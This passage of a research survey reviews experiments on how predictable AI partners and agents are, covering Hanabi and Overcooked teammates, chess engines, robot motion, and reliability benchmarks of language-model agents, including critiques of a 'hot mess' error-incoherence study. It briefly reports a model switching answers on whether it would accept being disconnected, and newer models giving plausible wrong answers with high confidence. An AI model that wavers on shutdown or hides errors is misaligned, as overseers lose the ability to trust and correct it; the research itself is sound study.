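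| Single model trained for the team's result | 65.0 | 70.9 |
| Switching between the second and third types | 82.6 | 75.1 |

The fourth row supports the idea that a weaker AI can be the better partner. That model was almost 5 percentage points less accurate than the standard one, but the team did 1.8 points better with it. The switching system produced the best team result, but it was also by far the most accurate AI, so its success isn't evidence for giving up accuracy. Adding the person lowered its score from 82.6% to 75.1%. The comparison with the standard model isn't quite even, because Amin and colleagues stopped training the models early, at about human accuracy, to leave the person something to contribute.

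Amin and colleagues simulated the people in these team decisions. They had collected people's answers to 500 of the photographs, and used these to simulate what people would decide and how confident they would be. The results therefore depend on the assumption that trust rises and falls with agreement. Earlier experiments give some support for such a link, but not for the exact formula.

The simulation also leaves out a likely harm, because simulated people who are confident never change their minds, so it makes no difference to them when the AI confirms their mistakes. A real doctor who was confident but wrong might have looked again if the AI had disagreed. And a doctor who learned that the system was built to agree with confident users would have little reason to be reassured by its agreement.

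## Experiments in which people and AI agents carry out a task together

In the experiments described so far, an AI gave an answer or flew a spaceship while a person judged whether it would succeed. When a person and an AI agent both act, the person also has to anticipate what the agent will do next, because their best move often depends on it. Most of the evidence comes from games, which are easy to repeat and give every team a score.

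Experiments on human-AI teams record three outcomes that are easy to confuse: how well the team scored, which partner people preferred, and how predictable people found the partner. Few of them deliberately vary the agent's predictability. Most compare agents that differ in many ways, which may or may not include predictability.

### Hanabi, a game of hints

In Hanabi, two to five players work together to build five piles of cards, one for each colour, in order from 1 to 5. Every card they place scores a point, so the maximum is 25. In the two-player version, each player holds five cards facing away from them, so they can see their partner's cards but not their own.

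On each turn, a player can play a card, discard a card or use a hint. If a played card doesn't fit on a pile, the team loses one of its three lives. The team starts with eight hints and gains one with each discard. A hint points out all the partner's cards of one colour or one number, and the rules forbid any other communication.

The team rarely has enough hints to describe every card fully, so good players rely on conventions. For example, a hint about a card the partner has just drawn often means "play this now". The hint works only if the partner reads it that way, so each player has to predict how the other will respond.

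Many Hanabi agents learn by reinforcement learning, trying out actions and coming to favour the ones that earn reward. They usually train with copies of themselves and can develop conventions that no other player knows. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) paired agents from separate training runs, and the pairs scored barely above zero.

In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) collected the average scores published in earlier studies. The table shows the scores for four of the agents.

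| Agent | With a copy of itself | With unfamiliar AI partners | With people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional AI (rule-based) | 12.6 | 13.8 | 15.0 |
| SAD (learned) | 24.0 | 3.0 | no figure |
| SAD+AUX (learned) | 24.0 | 21.1 | 9.2 |
| Other-Play (learned) | 24.1 | 22.5 | 15.8 |

In the card game Hanabi, Intentional AI scored about half as much as SAD+AUX when each played with a copy of itself, but nearly 6 points more than SAD+AUX when each played with people. According to *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021), agents like Intentional AI use an explicit model of the human player along with conventions that people follow. It also reports that pairs of people on a popular Hanabi website score 17 on average.

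These figures support the claim that a weaker but more predictable system can make a better partner. Siu and colleagues advise caution in comparing them because they come from different studies with different players and deals, but 6 points is a large gap. But Other-Play, whose training discourages arbitrary conventions, has the highest score in every column, so a strong agent doesn't have to be a poor partner. Its score with people comes from a small experiment.

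### A learned partner and a rule-based one

Siu and colleagues then compared Other-Play with SmartBot, the best rule-based agent at the time. SmartBot scores 23.0 on average when paired with a copy of itself, so it is about as competent as Other-Play. Each of 29 people played three games with one agent and three with the other, without knowing which was which.

Team scores did not differ significantly between the agents. This doesn't show that the agents were equally good partners, because there were so few games and so much luck in the deal. Of the five participants whose totals differed most between the two agents, four did better with Other-Play.

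Participants nevertheless preferred SmartBot, trusted it more, and thought it was the better player. They also felt that they understood it better and that it understood them better. One participant scored 70 out of 75 over three games with Other-Play and 35 with SmartBot, but expressed the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. Two others who had come within a point of a perfect game with Other-Play expressed the same preference.

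Many of the complaints were about hints. "I gave him information and he just throws it away," one participant said of Other-Play. Lincoln Laboratory, the MIT research centre that ran the study, reports that people found the agent unpredictable and unreliable, and that one participant called SmartBot dumb but workable. Some stopped trying to cooperate with Other-Play. Other-Play's training doesn't remove every private convention. Some versions use a colour hint as a signal to discard the fifth card, which a person could learn only by watching many games.

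The 19 participants who considered themselves experienced rated Other-Play much lower than the 10 novices did, while the two groups rated SmartBot about the same. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts rely on recognising familiar situations, which they can't do with a partner that plays strangely. They also note that experience went with higher scores only in games with SmartBot, but the correlations, 0.25 for SmartBot and 0.19 for Other-Play, are too close to support much of a contrast.

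The study did not measure how well people could predict either agent. Its measure of felt predictability was a question about which agent was more "reliable", but an unreliable partner can still be predictable. The study also did not vary an agent's predictability while keeping the rest of its play the same. It does show that people can strongly prefer one of two partners without scoring significantly better with it, and the other partner's unpredictability is a plausible reason.

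Ross Allen, one of the researchers, expects people would come to trust the learned agent if it could explain its odd moves after the game. These explanations would make the agent easier to predict without changing how it plays.

### Which agents people rate as good teammates

*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment on which properties of an agent people like. Each of the 241 participants played four games of Hanabi with one agent and four with another. The eight agents in the experiment included RandomBot, which picked legal moves at random. Participants rated each partner on six statements about teamwork, trust, understanding and predictability, and the researchers added up the ratings.

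They then correlated this rating with the team's score and with measures taken from games between AI agents. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one. The table leaves out RandomBot, whose extreme values distort the results.

| Measure | Correlation with teamwork rating |
|---|---|
| Team's score with the person | 0.20 |
| Agent's score with a copy of itself | 0.17 |
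| Agent's score with separately trained versions of itself (learned agents only) | 0.23 |
| Agent's score with unrelated AI agents | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Variety of the agent's actions | 0.30 |
| Variety of its responses to its partner's actions | 0.23 |
| How much each action reveals about the next player's action | 0.33 (curved relationship) |
| How little the agent's actions depend on the situation | −0.22 |
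| How often it discards a card that it has enough information to play | −0.20 |
| How often it plays a card that it has enough information to know will fit | 0.17 |

A correlation of 0.20 means the score accounted for only about 4% of the variation in ratings. Even the highest figure in the table, 0.33, corresponds to about 11%. So a developer could not use any of these measures to predict with any confidence how much a particular person will like an agent.

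The result for variety may seem to count against predictability, since people gave higher ratings to agents with more varied actions. Siu and colleagues measured variety by entropy:

*H* = −Σ *p*(*x*) log *p*(*x*)

Here *p*(*x*) is the share of the agent's turns on which it takes action *x*. Entropy is highest when the agent uses every action equally often, but such an agent can still be easy to predict. If it hinted, played and discarded in strict rotation, its entropy would be at the maximum and its partner would know every move in advance. High entropy may just mean that the agent responds to more kinds of situation.

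A measure of how much one action reveals about the next is closer to action predictability. For example, if a player always discards after a hint, an observer who sees the hint can predict the discard. People gave the highest ratings to agents with intermediate values on this measure. Two agents with the highest values got lower ratings, and Siu and colleagues suspect that these agents coordinated in ways people couldn't follow.

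A serious weakness of these comparisons is that each measure from games between AI agents has only one value per agent. Without RandomBot, hundreds of ratings therefore provide just seven points along the scale. A curve can fit seven points well by chance, and the agents differ in many respects, which Siu and colleagues acknowledge. The team's score, by contrast, varies between participants and depends partly on the deal, which lowers its correlation with the rating. The experiment therefore provides stronger evidence that score alone doesn't determine preference than that some other measure determines it.

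Obvious mistakes seem to be particularly harmful. In the fitted line, an agent that discards a playable card on one more turn in a hundred is rated 9 points lower on a 35-point scale. None of the seven agents did this on more than about 0.5% of turns, so the estimate extrapolates beyond the data. Participants could also press a button when a partner's move looked questionable. For 43% of the presses that followed a played card, the information available to the agent was enough to show that the card wouldn't fit. The other presses may have followed subtler mistakes, or good moves that people didn't expect.

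Learned agents can also be popular, and some of the highest ratings went to those trained by off-belief learning, a method that prevents private conventions. The first version, OBL1, takes hints literally. Each later version assumes that its partner plays like the previous version, so conventions develop in steps from a starting point that anyone could work out. When paired with copies of themselves, OBL1 averaged 21.3, OBL2 averaged 23.4 and OBL4 averaged 24.2, the highest of all eight agents.

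Taking every hint literally lowered scores by about 3 points, but OBL2 regained most of them by adding one layer of assumptions. These agents also scored better with people than Other-Play did, although Other-Play did better with unrelated AI agents. An agent can evidently play as well as any competing agent without relying on secret conventions.

SmartBot and Other-Play received similar ratings this time, although participants in 2021 had strongly preferred SmartBot. The mix of participants may explain the difference. Most people in the larger experiment had little experience of Hanabi, and the novices in the earlier one had also rated the two agents similarly. The people who dislike strange partners may mainly be experts. Siu and colleagues did not separately analyse responses to the statement "The bot is predictable", so their results don't show how much perceived predictability contributed.

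### Chess engines for weaker partners

The Hanabi agents that did badly with people had learned to play with partners like themselves. A strong chess engine can fail similarly by starting a plan that its weaker partner can't carry out. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade and colleagues, 2024) trained engines to allow for a partner's weaker play. In one of the paper's games, chance decides before each move which of two partners will make it. In another, one partner names a type of piece and the other chooses a move for a piece of that type.

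Engines trained for these games did better with a weak partner than a stronger engine did, although they were worse at ordinary chess. To see how this can happen, suppose one plan wins 95% of the time if the next move is exactly right and 20% of the time otherwise, while a safer plan wins 80% of the time whatever comes next. A strong engine playing alone should choose the first plan. If a coin decides who moves next, and the partner finds the right move only half the time, the first plan wins about 76% of the time, so the safer plan is better.

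The result supports the claim that a less competent system can be the better partner, but predictability isn't the reason. In this example, the engine has to predict its partner, but not vice versa. The partners were versions of Maia, a program that imitates human chess players, so the experiments didn't measure what people would prefer. Part of the gain came from setting traps for the weak player on the other side, which wouldn't help a team with no opponent.

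### Agents that make way for the person

Mayer, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, tested how far an agent should adapt to a human partner. Their 287 participants played a game in which a person and an agent each steer a marker around a circular field to catch moving targets worth different numbers of points. A target disappears once either player catches it, so time is wasted when both chase the same one. The field held at most 5 targets in some rounds and 15 in others.

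All five agents used the same method to plan a route through up to three targets. Four also took the person's movements into account. Each participant played with two of the agents and said which they preferred. The percentages show how often participants chose each agent over the one it was paired with.

| Agent | What it does | Chosen with up to 5 targets | Chosen with up to 15 targets |
|---|---|---|---|
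| Ignorant | Takes the best route for itself, whatever the person is doing | 20% | 23% |
| Omit | Avoids targets that the person is about to catch | 65% | 62% |
| Divide | Does the same, and keeps to the half of the field away from the person | 49% | 68% |
| Delay | Behaves like Omit, but waits about as long as the person does before choosing | 50% | 54% |
| Bottom-Feeder | Behaves like Omit, but goes for the least valuable targets | 67% | 44% |

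Ignorant scored the most points of any agent, but people scored the fewest when they played with it. With few targets, teams with Ignorant had the highest combined score, and teams with Omit scored nearly as many points. With many targets, teams with Omit scored slightly more, but the difference was not significant. Avoiding the person's targets therefore made an agent about three times as popular and reduced the team's score little or not at all.

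Participants preferred agents whose scores were close to their own, and they minded falling behind the agent more than getting ahead of it. When targets were scarce, they disliked agents that took targets they were already chasing. Neither player's score by itself predicted well which agent a participant would choose.

Agents that showed more consideration for their partner did not seem more predictable to participants. Average agreement with "I understood the bot's intentions" did not differ between the agents, even though their popularity differed greatly. One likely reason is that the game marked each agent's target, so participants could see what even Ignorant would do next. When there were many targets, participants did tend to choose the agent in a pair that they felt they understood better, though the evidence for this was moderate.

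The agents did share one feature designed to make them predictable. Each kept to its current plan unless a new one promised at least 20% more points. An agent with a plan worth 20 points would ignore a new one worth 23 but switch to one worth 24. Mayer and colleagues chose this threshold because people in pilot tests found agents with lower ones erratic and agents with higher ones rigid. They used it for every agent and don't report how scores changed with the threshold. Varying it would have directly tested how many points a steadier agent gives up and whether its partner makes up the difference.

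### Movement that shows where a robot is going

A robot without a screen can't show its next target, so people have to infer its intentions from how it moves. Research on robot motion distinguishes predictable motion, which is what an observer would expect if they already knew the goal, from legible motion, which lets an observer who doesn't know the goal work it out early.

Anca Dragan and colleagues argued in 2013 that legibility and predictability can conflict. In their 2021 study, Siu and colleagues report Dragan's conclusion that legibility matters more when a robot works closely with a person. They think the same is true of Hanabi, where a player has to work out what a partner intends from very few signals.

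A made-up example shows the conflict and how much it might matter. Two cups stand 20 cm apart, and a robot's hand starts 50 cm in front of the point midway between them. The straight path to the right-hand cup is 51 cm long and takes about 1 second at 50 cm per second. Suppose an observer can tell which cup the robot is reaching for once the hand is 8 cm to the right of centre. On the straight path, the hand reaches that point after 0.82 seconds, when the movement is nearly over.

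If the hand swings out 20 cm to the right by the halfway point and then turns in towards the cup, the path is 59 cm long. The movement takes 0.16 seconds (about 16%) longer, but the observer can tell which cup the robot is reaching for after 0.26 seconds. A colleague waiting to pick up the other cup can then start more than half a second sooner, so the pair may still finish earlier.

Someone who already knew which cup the robot was reaching for would gain nothing from the detour and might find it odd. For them, the straight path is both faster and more predictable. Whether the more predictable path takes longer therefore depends on what the observer knows.

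### Seeing or choosing how a partner will behave

A display could give the observer the same information without a detour. In *Controllable Complementarity*, McDonald and Gonzalez (2025) tested how people respond to such information in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two chefs share a kitchen, put onions in a pot, and plate and deliver the soup. The team scores a point for each dish it delivers.

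McDonald and Gonzalez trained an agent whose habits people can adjust. During training, it earned the team's points plus extra rewards for particular jobs:

total reward = team reward + Σ weight × number of times the agent does the job

The weights changed randomly between training games, and the agent received them as input. It therefore learned to do a job more often when its weight was positive and less often when it was negative. After training, a person can set a job's weight to 1 to encourage it, −1 to discourage it, or 0 for neither.

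In a first experiment, 59 people played with the adjustable agent, whose weights were hidden and set to neutral, and with an ordinary agent trained with copies of itself. In four of five kitchens, teams with the adjustable agent delivered significantly more dishes, and most people preferred it. McDonald and Gonzalez think that the changing weights had a similar effect to training with many different partners.

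In a second experiment, 116 people played with the adjustable agent under three conditions: they chose its settings, saw the settings but couldn't change them, or played with the settings hidden. After each round, they rated the agent on a 21-point scale. The table gives the average difference in ratings from the hidden condition, adjusted for the team's score, the kitchen and the agent's settings.

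| Condition | Predictable | Effective | Enjoyable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settings shown but fixed | +1.76 | +0.39 (not significant) | +0.18 (not significant) |
| Settings chosen by the participant | +2.09 | +1.55 | +1.39 |

Of the experiments in this section with clear results, the comparison between shown and hidden settings comes closest to varying predictability itself. The agent is equally competent in both conditions, and only what the person knows about it changes. Seeing the settings made the agent feel more predictable, but not clearly more effective or enjoyable. Being able to choose the settings made it feel more effective and enjoyable, but no more predictable than seeing them did. This suggests that some of the appeal of predictable partners in other studies may come from control.

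If knowing the settings helps people coordinate, the team will deliver more dishes, and people will probably like the agent more as a result. The table leaves out this benefit because it adjusts for score. McDonald and Gonzalez don't report whether teams scored more when people could see the settings, so their results don't show whether predictability improves team performance.

McDonald and Gonzalez also looked at the settings participants chose for their favourite kind of partner in a final round. In three of the five kitchens, people tended to encourage one job and discourage the other, even though other settings had scored as well or better. McDonald and Gonzalez interpret this as a sign that people will give up some points for a partner whose behavior they can predict. Participants earned a bonus for each dish, so this choice could cost them money. However, they had played only a few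 rounds in each kitchen and may not have known which settings scored best. Some may also have wanted to do one of the jobs themselves.

### Asking people what the agent will do next

None of these experiments checked whether people could predict their partner's actions. Nagy, Verhagen and colleagues (2021) tested this in a small student project, *Influence of shared information on predictability in human-agent teams*. A person and an agent searched rooms for coloured blocks and delivered them in a set order. The experimenter paused the task at certain moments to ask the person questions such as which room the agent would enter next.

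The agent shared different information with different groups. Participants predicted its actions correctly 82% of the time when it shared what it had found, 89% when it shared what it was doing, 85% when it shared both, and 89% when it shared both with reasons. These differences were not significant, but with only 27 participants and such an easy task, the experiment was unlikely to detect any. How predictable the agent felt to participants did not differ significantly between groups either.

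Nagy and colleagues report a correlation of 0.72 between correct predictions and the team's efficiency. Comparing the four groups' average accuracy with their average completion times gives the same figure, but a positive correlation with time means that groups with more accurate predictions tended to be slower. Four averages are far too few to establish whether predictable agents make teams faster or slower.

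The group whose agent also gave reasons was the slowest, taking 920 time steps on average, compared with 734 for the group whose agent reported only what it had found. Nagy and colleagues suggest that people spent the extra time reading the messages. The difference may be due to chance, but it is the kind of delay Klein and colleagues had in mind when they wrote that predictability takes time and energy. Testing the agent alone would not reveal this delay.

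## Repeated tests of models of differing capability

Games with a handful of agents include too few systems to show whether AI systems become less predictable as they become more capable. A good test gives models of different strengths the same tasks and runs each task several times. Two large studies published in 2026 did this. Both contain results that seem to show stronger models behaving less predictably, but how the scores work explains many of these results.

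### Fifteen models over two years

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026, from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. All three companies have since released stronger models. Each model worked as an agent on two benchmarks. The first, GAIA, has 165 research tasks that require browsing the web, handling files and running code. The second, the corrected version of τ-bench, has 26 airline help-desk tasks in which the agent talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings in a database.

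The researchers ran every task five times. They also reworded each instruction in five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed details such as the format of dates.

Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, but the overall reliability score rose only slightly. The table shows how the results differed between the benchmarks.

| Measure | τ-bench | GAIA |
|---|---|---|
| Overall reliability | Moderate improvement | Hardly any improvement |
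| Calibration | Improved, most clearly in Claude models, but all agents remained overconfident | Improved, most clearly in Claude models |
| Discrimination | Generally improved | Flat, and worse in some of the newest models |
| Accuracy after rewording | Little loss for most leading models | Large loss for several models |
| Accuracy when tools fail or formats change | Little loss for most models | Little loss for most models |

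Outcome consistency was modest throughout, and even the newest models did not reliably improve on both benchmarks. Agents tended to use the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order. On GAIA, their computing use also varied widely. Some of that variation may arise because web pages change and load unreliably, but a customer who pays for each run still faces an unpredictable bill.

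Larger models generally had better calibration and robustness and broke fewer rules, but smaller models were often at least as consistent. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a larger model can solve a task in more ways and so uses different ones on different runs, but they did not test this explanation.

### How a stronger model can score worse

The overall score can stay nearly flat even when things that users care about improve a lot. It is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, and outcome consistency is one of three parts of consistency, so it has a weight of one ninth. If outcome consistency rose from 0.5 to 0.8, the overall score would rise by only about 0.03. Another two ninths of the score come from coping with tool failures and format changes, where most models were already close to the maximum.

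The test settings may also have disadvantaged newer models. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, ran on their default settings because users can't set their temperature to zero. These models are more common among recent releases, and some of their inconsistency may come from randomness that didn't affect the older models. Even so, reasoning models were generally more reliable than other models, though not significantly more consistent on τ-bench.

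Smaller models can also score high on consistency because they fail the same tasks every time. Suppose a weak model always fails eight of ten tasks and has an even chance on the other two. Its accuracy is 10% and its outcome consistency is 0.8. A strong model always succeeds on five tasks, including those two, always fails one and has an even chance on the other four. Its accuracy is 70%, but its consistency is only 0.6. The strong model is inconsistent only on tasks that the weak one always fails, so the weak model's higher consistency is no reason to prefer it. Rabanser and colleagues think this effect is likely on GAIA's harder tasks, where some models became more consistent as their accuracy fell.

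Discrimination, which doesn't automatically rise with accuracy, is the most informative of these measures for judging whether failures have become harder to pick out. The results differ between the two benchmarks. Even if discrimination falls, a user isn't necessarily worse off.

A model's discrimination can fall because it no longer makes the failures that were easy to spot. Suppose an old model attempts 100 tasks. It gets 60 right and states 90% confidence on each. It fails 30 because a web page won't load, and states 20% confidence on those. It fails the other 10 because it misreads the question, but still states 90% confidence. Its discrimination is 0.88, counting ties as half. A new model finds a way round the loading problem and gets those 30 tasks right with 90% confidence, but is otherwise the same. Its discrimination is 0.5, which is no better than guessing, even though it gets 30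 more tasks right and the number of unexpected failures is still 10. The results for GAIA don't show how much of the decline in discrimination has this cause.

### Objections to measuring reliability separately

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability will remain a concern as models improve, even though a perfect model would be perfectly consistent. They expect researchers to keep writing harder benchmarks, so leading models will keep failing some tasks. Developers will still need to know whether a model fails the same tasks each time, because they can fix those failures or keep those tasks away from the model.

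The reply is persuasive for users who give each new model harder work, but weaker for a company whose work stays the same, such as an airline that answers the same kinds of refund request every year. Once a model gets nearly all of those requests right, it cannot be very inconsistent, though the company will still want to know which ones it gets wrong.

Another objection is that people don't always want consistency. Rabanser and colleagues accept this and suggest that users weight the measures to suit their purpose. They add that an agent with a fixed sequence of steps is easier to audit but may adapt less well, and that training a model to be consistent could reduce the exploration through which it finds new strategies. Either effect would be a drawback of predictability, but both are conjectures so far, because the study did not train any model to be more consistent.

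How much reliability an agent needs also depends on whether someone checks its work. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of its tasks may be a useful assistant to someone who reviews all its work, but unacceptable if it acts alone.

### Whether the same mistake comes back

An agent that fails a task five times out of five has perfect outcome consistency, even if it gives five different wrong answers. Hägele and colleagues measured how much such wrong answers differ. They tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and a range of open-weight Qwen3 models. These were current in the summer of 2025 but are now well behind the best models.

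The tasks included graduate-level science questions (GPQA), general knowledge questions (MMLU), repairs to real software (SWE-bench) and questions about AI safety, such as whether the model would accept being shut down. Each model attempted each task at least 30 times. On one question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between the two possible answers on almost every run, though Hägele and colleagues chose that example because it was among the most extreme.

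Their most robust finding is that error-incoherence, the share of error that comes from variation and not from a repeated mistake, rises with the length of a model's reasoning. They found this by sorting the questions by how long a model reasoned about them on average. Error-incoherence also rose on SWE-bench as the agents took more actions.

Models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty could explain this pattern. To check, Hägele and colleagues compared runs on the same question. Runs with reasoning longer than the question's median had much higher error-incoherence than shorter runs, but about the same accuracy. So if a model reasons for unusually long about a question, its user has reason to suspect that another run might give a different answer, but little reason to think that the long run's answer is more likely to be wrong.

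Model size mattered less than length, and its effect depended on the difficulty of the question. Larger Qwen3 models, up to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), were more accurate on questions of every difficulty. Error-incoherence fell with size on easy questions and stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, though that last trend was noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern, but error-incoherence in Meta's Llama 3 models did not rise on the hardest MMLU questions.

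The rise on hard questions occurred because the larger models' variance shrank more slowly than their bias. Their answers still varied less than the smaller models' answers, so they should, if anything, have been easier to predict.

This seems to conflict with the finding by Rabanser and colleagues that smaller agents were often more consistent, but ignorance affects the two studies' results differently. An agent that doesn't know how to complete a research task usually fails every time, which counts as consistent. A model that doesn't know the answer to a multiple-choice question may pick a different option on each run, which counts as variance. A weak model can therefore look consistent in one study and inconsistent in the other without behaving differently.

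Hägele and colleagues also report two settings in which error-incoherence clearly rose with capability, but neither provides much evidence about repeated runs. In one, they trained small networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. Larger networks got closer, and their bias shrank faster than their variance. But each network always chose its most likely output, so it would have followed the same path again from the same starting point. The variance must therefore come from differences between the 4,096 starting points.

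In a 2023 survey, five people ranked 60 AI models, animals, humans and institutions by intelligence, and six others ranked them by how coherent their behavior was. Those ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence. The result reflects the opinions of 11 people, and an institution can seem incoherent just because it pursues many aims at once.

### Criticism of the "hot mess" study

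The study drew criticism almost at once, much of it about the word "incoherence", which the original version used instead of "error-incoherence". In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a post on the forum LessWrong, RobertM imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Under the study's definition, this model is almost completely incoherent although it hardly ever errs, while a broken model that gives the same answer to every question is perfectly coherent. RobertM argues that readers will take the word in its ordinary sense and draw conclusions about powerful AI that the numbers don't support.

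Members of the research team conceded much of this in their replies to *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*. They wrote that a term like "cross-sample error-consistency" would have been more precise, and the revised paper uses "error-incoherence". They also agreed that they had not studied other kinds of coherence, such as how few errors a model makes, and that some of their writing overstated what the results imply for superintelligent systems. They defended the measure itself, on the grounds that it describes what a model's failures look like when they happen, which is separate from the total error.

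The two sides also disagreed about model size. RobertM pointed out that in most experiments, larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones. With Gemma 3, for example, incoherence fell with size in four of five groups of questions and rose slightly in the hardest group. The team replied that incoherence clearly rose with capability in two of their three main settings. But those two settings, the survey and the bowl-shaped surface, are the weakest evidence on how real models behave from run to run. In their revised summary, Hägele and colleagues call the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence "inconsistent", which fits the results much better than a general rise would.

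A reader of the post objected that the link with difficulty is obvious, because harder tasks cause more slips and slips vary. But harder tasks can also cause more repeated mistakes, as when a trick question leads a model to the same wrong answer every time, so the link doesn't follow from the slips alone. Another reader noted that the best strategy is sometimes to choose at random. The penalty taker described earlier, who shoots left a third of the time, would seem incoherent to anyone who expected the same shot every time.

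*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* accepts the correlation with reasoning length but questions what it shows about the models. For many questions, a short argument may be able to make only one answer plausible, while a long argument can make several plausible. Longer reasoning would then be correlated with more varied answers for any model, because of the nature of the questions. Comparing short and long runs on the same question doesn't rule out this explanation.

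One of the study's experiments supports this doubt. When Hägele and colleagues told models to reason for longer, accuracy improved, and error-incoherence fell slightly in every model except Sonnet 4. If long reasoning made answers erratic, error-incoherence should have risen. Unusually long reasoning therefore looks more like a sign of erratic answers than a cause of them, but it can still help predict them.

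A third post, *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, argues that failures with different causes need different remedies. An agent may lose track of something it read much earlier, never look for information it needed, or have all the information and still choose badly. The post proposes repeating the failed runs with the relevant information inserted just before the decision, and then with an explicit option to ask for more information. Failures that persist after both changes would be bad choices. The writer expects lost information to explain most failures in long tasks, but ran no tests. If the writer is right, an overseer could forecast many failures by noting how long ago the agent read its instructions.

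### Mistakes on easy questions

Reliability on easy questions matters for supervision because people tend to check only the answers to hard ones. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Martínez-Plumed et al., *Nature*, 2024) compared successive models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families. Models did better on questions that people found easy, but even the strongest models were not reliably right at any level of difficulty. Newer models also avoided fewer questions, giving plausible but wrong answers where earlier models had often avoided answering.

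Users can easily recognise when a model has dodged a question. Suppose an early model answers 40 out of 100 questions correctly, dodges 40 and gets 20 wrong, while its successor answers 70 correctly, dodges 5 and gets 25 wrong. The successor is better by most standards, and it gets a smaller share of the questions it answers wrong (26% instead of 33%). But the user receives 25 wrong answers instead of 20, and five out of six failures look like proper answers, up from one in three.

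The models in that comparison are now several generations old, so its error rates are weak evidence about current ones. But even a model that rarely gets easy questions wrong can be hard to predict. Suppose a model gets 97 out of 100 easy questions right on an average run. If it always fails the same three, a user can find them in one run and avoid them. But if it instead has a 25% chance of failing each of 12 questions, it still averages three failures per run, and a user who lists the failures from one run will miss about nine of the questions it could fail later.

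### Forecasting success from what a task demands

A forecaster can rate what each task demands and compare that with what the model can do, instead of listing individual failures. For the imaginary self-driving cars in *Predictable Artificial Intelligence*, the demands of a journey include the number of bends and the thickness of the fog. Language models face far more kinds of task, and nobody can directly measure how much reasoning a question needs.

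*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) uses 18 scales for demands such as knowledge and reasoning. A language model rates every question on each scale by following written criteria. Researchers then look at how a tested model's success rate changes as a demand increases. The model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time.

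In a simplified version with one scale, the forecast could be

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−*k*(ability − demand)))

Here *k* determines how sharply success falls off as tasks get harder. If *k* is 1.5 and the model's ability is 4, it has an 82% chance of success on a task with a demand of 3 and an 18% chance on a task with a demand of 5. The higher *k* is, the clearer the error boundary and the narrower the range of demands over which success is hard to predict. Two models can have the same ability but different values of *k*, so the two parameters describe competence and predictability separately.

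In tests of 15 language models on 63 kinds of task, forecasts based on the ratings were more accurate than those from programs trained directly on the text of the questions. The advantage was greatest for kinds of task the forecaster had not seen, which is where a manager deciding whether to give an AI a new job most needs help.

Two close variants of an easy question would receive almost the same demand ratings, so the forecaster would give them almost the same chance of success, even if the model gets one right and the other wrong. Such failures would mostly remain as forecasting error. But the ratings still allow a fair comparison of models of differing capability, because the same forecaster can use the same task descriptions for all of them.

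### Why differences between models do not show a cost

Models from different companies and years differ in many ways besides capability. So even if such a comparison found that stronger models were harder to forecast, it wouldn't show that a developer has to give up capability to gain predictability.

Developers may also have worked harder on some properties than on others. Rabanser and colleagues suspect that companies deliberately trained their models to be better calibrated and safer, and that consistency was either harder to improve or not a priority. They can't confirm this because companies keep their training methods secret. If consistency was not a priority, its slow progress doesn't show how much competence developers would have to give up to improve it.

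Developers' choices about which models to release could by themselves make a trade-off appear. Suppose developers build equal numbers of four kinds of model: strong and predictable, strong and erratic, weak and predictable, and weak and erratic. Nobody would want the last kind, so developers don't release it. Every weak model that researchers can test is then predictable, but only half of the strong ones are. Strength and predictability therefore seem to conflict, although they were unrelated among all the models built.

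A fair test of the trade-off between competence and predictability changes a single model. The closest these studies come is an experiment in which Hägele and colleagues told models to reason for longer. Most of the models became both more accurate and slightly less erratic in their errors, but they used more computing and users had to wait longer.

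## Experiments that make a system more predictable and record the cost

An operator can get more predictable results from an unchanged system by refusing the tasks it is likely to fail. Researchers have also changed systems to make them more predictable and compared their scores with those of unchanged versions. Some changes made the system worse at its task, others left its ability intact but required more computing, and a few had no measurable downside.

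### Penalising unpredictable behavior

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns whatever behavior earns the most reward, however hard that behavior is for others to anticipate. To make the agent more predictable, a researcher can subtract a penalty:

training objective = expected reward − *k* × unpredictability

The researcher chooses the weight *k*. Ordinary training corresponds to *k* = 0.

In *Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization*, Jarne Ornia, Delimpaltadakis and colleagues (2023) measure an agent's unpredictability by its entropy rate, the average uncertainty about its next state given its past ones. A state includes things such as the agent's position and speed. For each state, they apply the entropy formula given earlier for the Hanabi agents' actions to the probabilities of the possible next states, then average the results over the states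 the agent visits. The result for a state is 0 if the same state always follows it, and 1 bit if two states are equally likely to follow.

An agent can lower its entropy rate by acting the same way every time, or by avoiding situations in which the same action has varying results. The training penalty directly encourages only the second, because it counts only the uncertainty that remains once the agent has chosen its action. A neural network estimates this uncertainty by predicting the next state. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that a non-random way of acting that minimises this simpler quantity also minimises the entropy rate.

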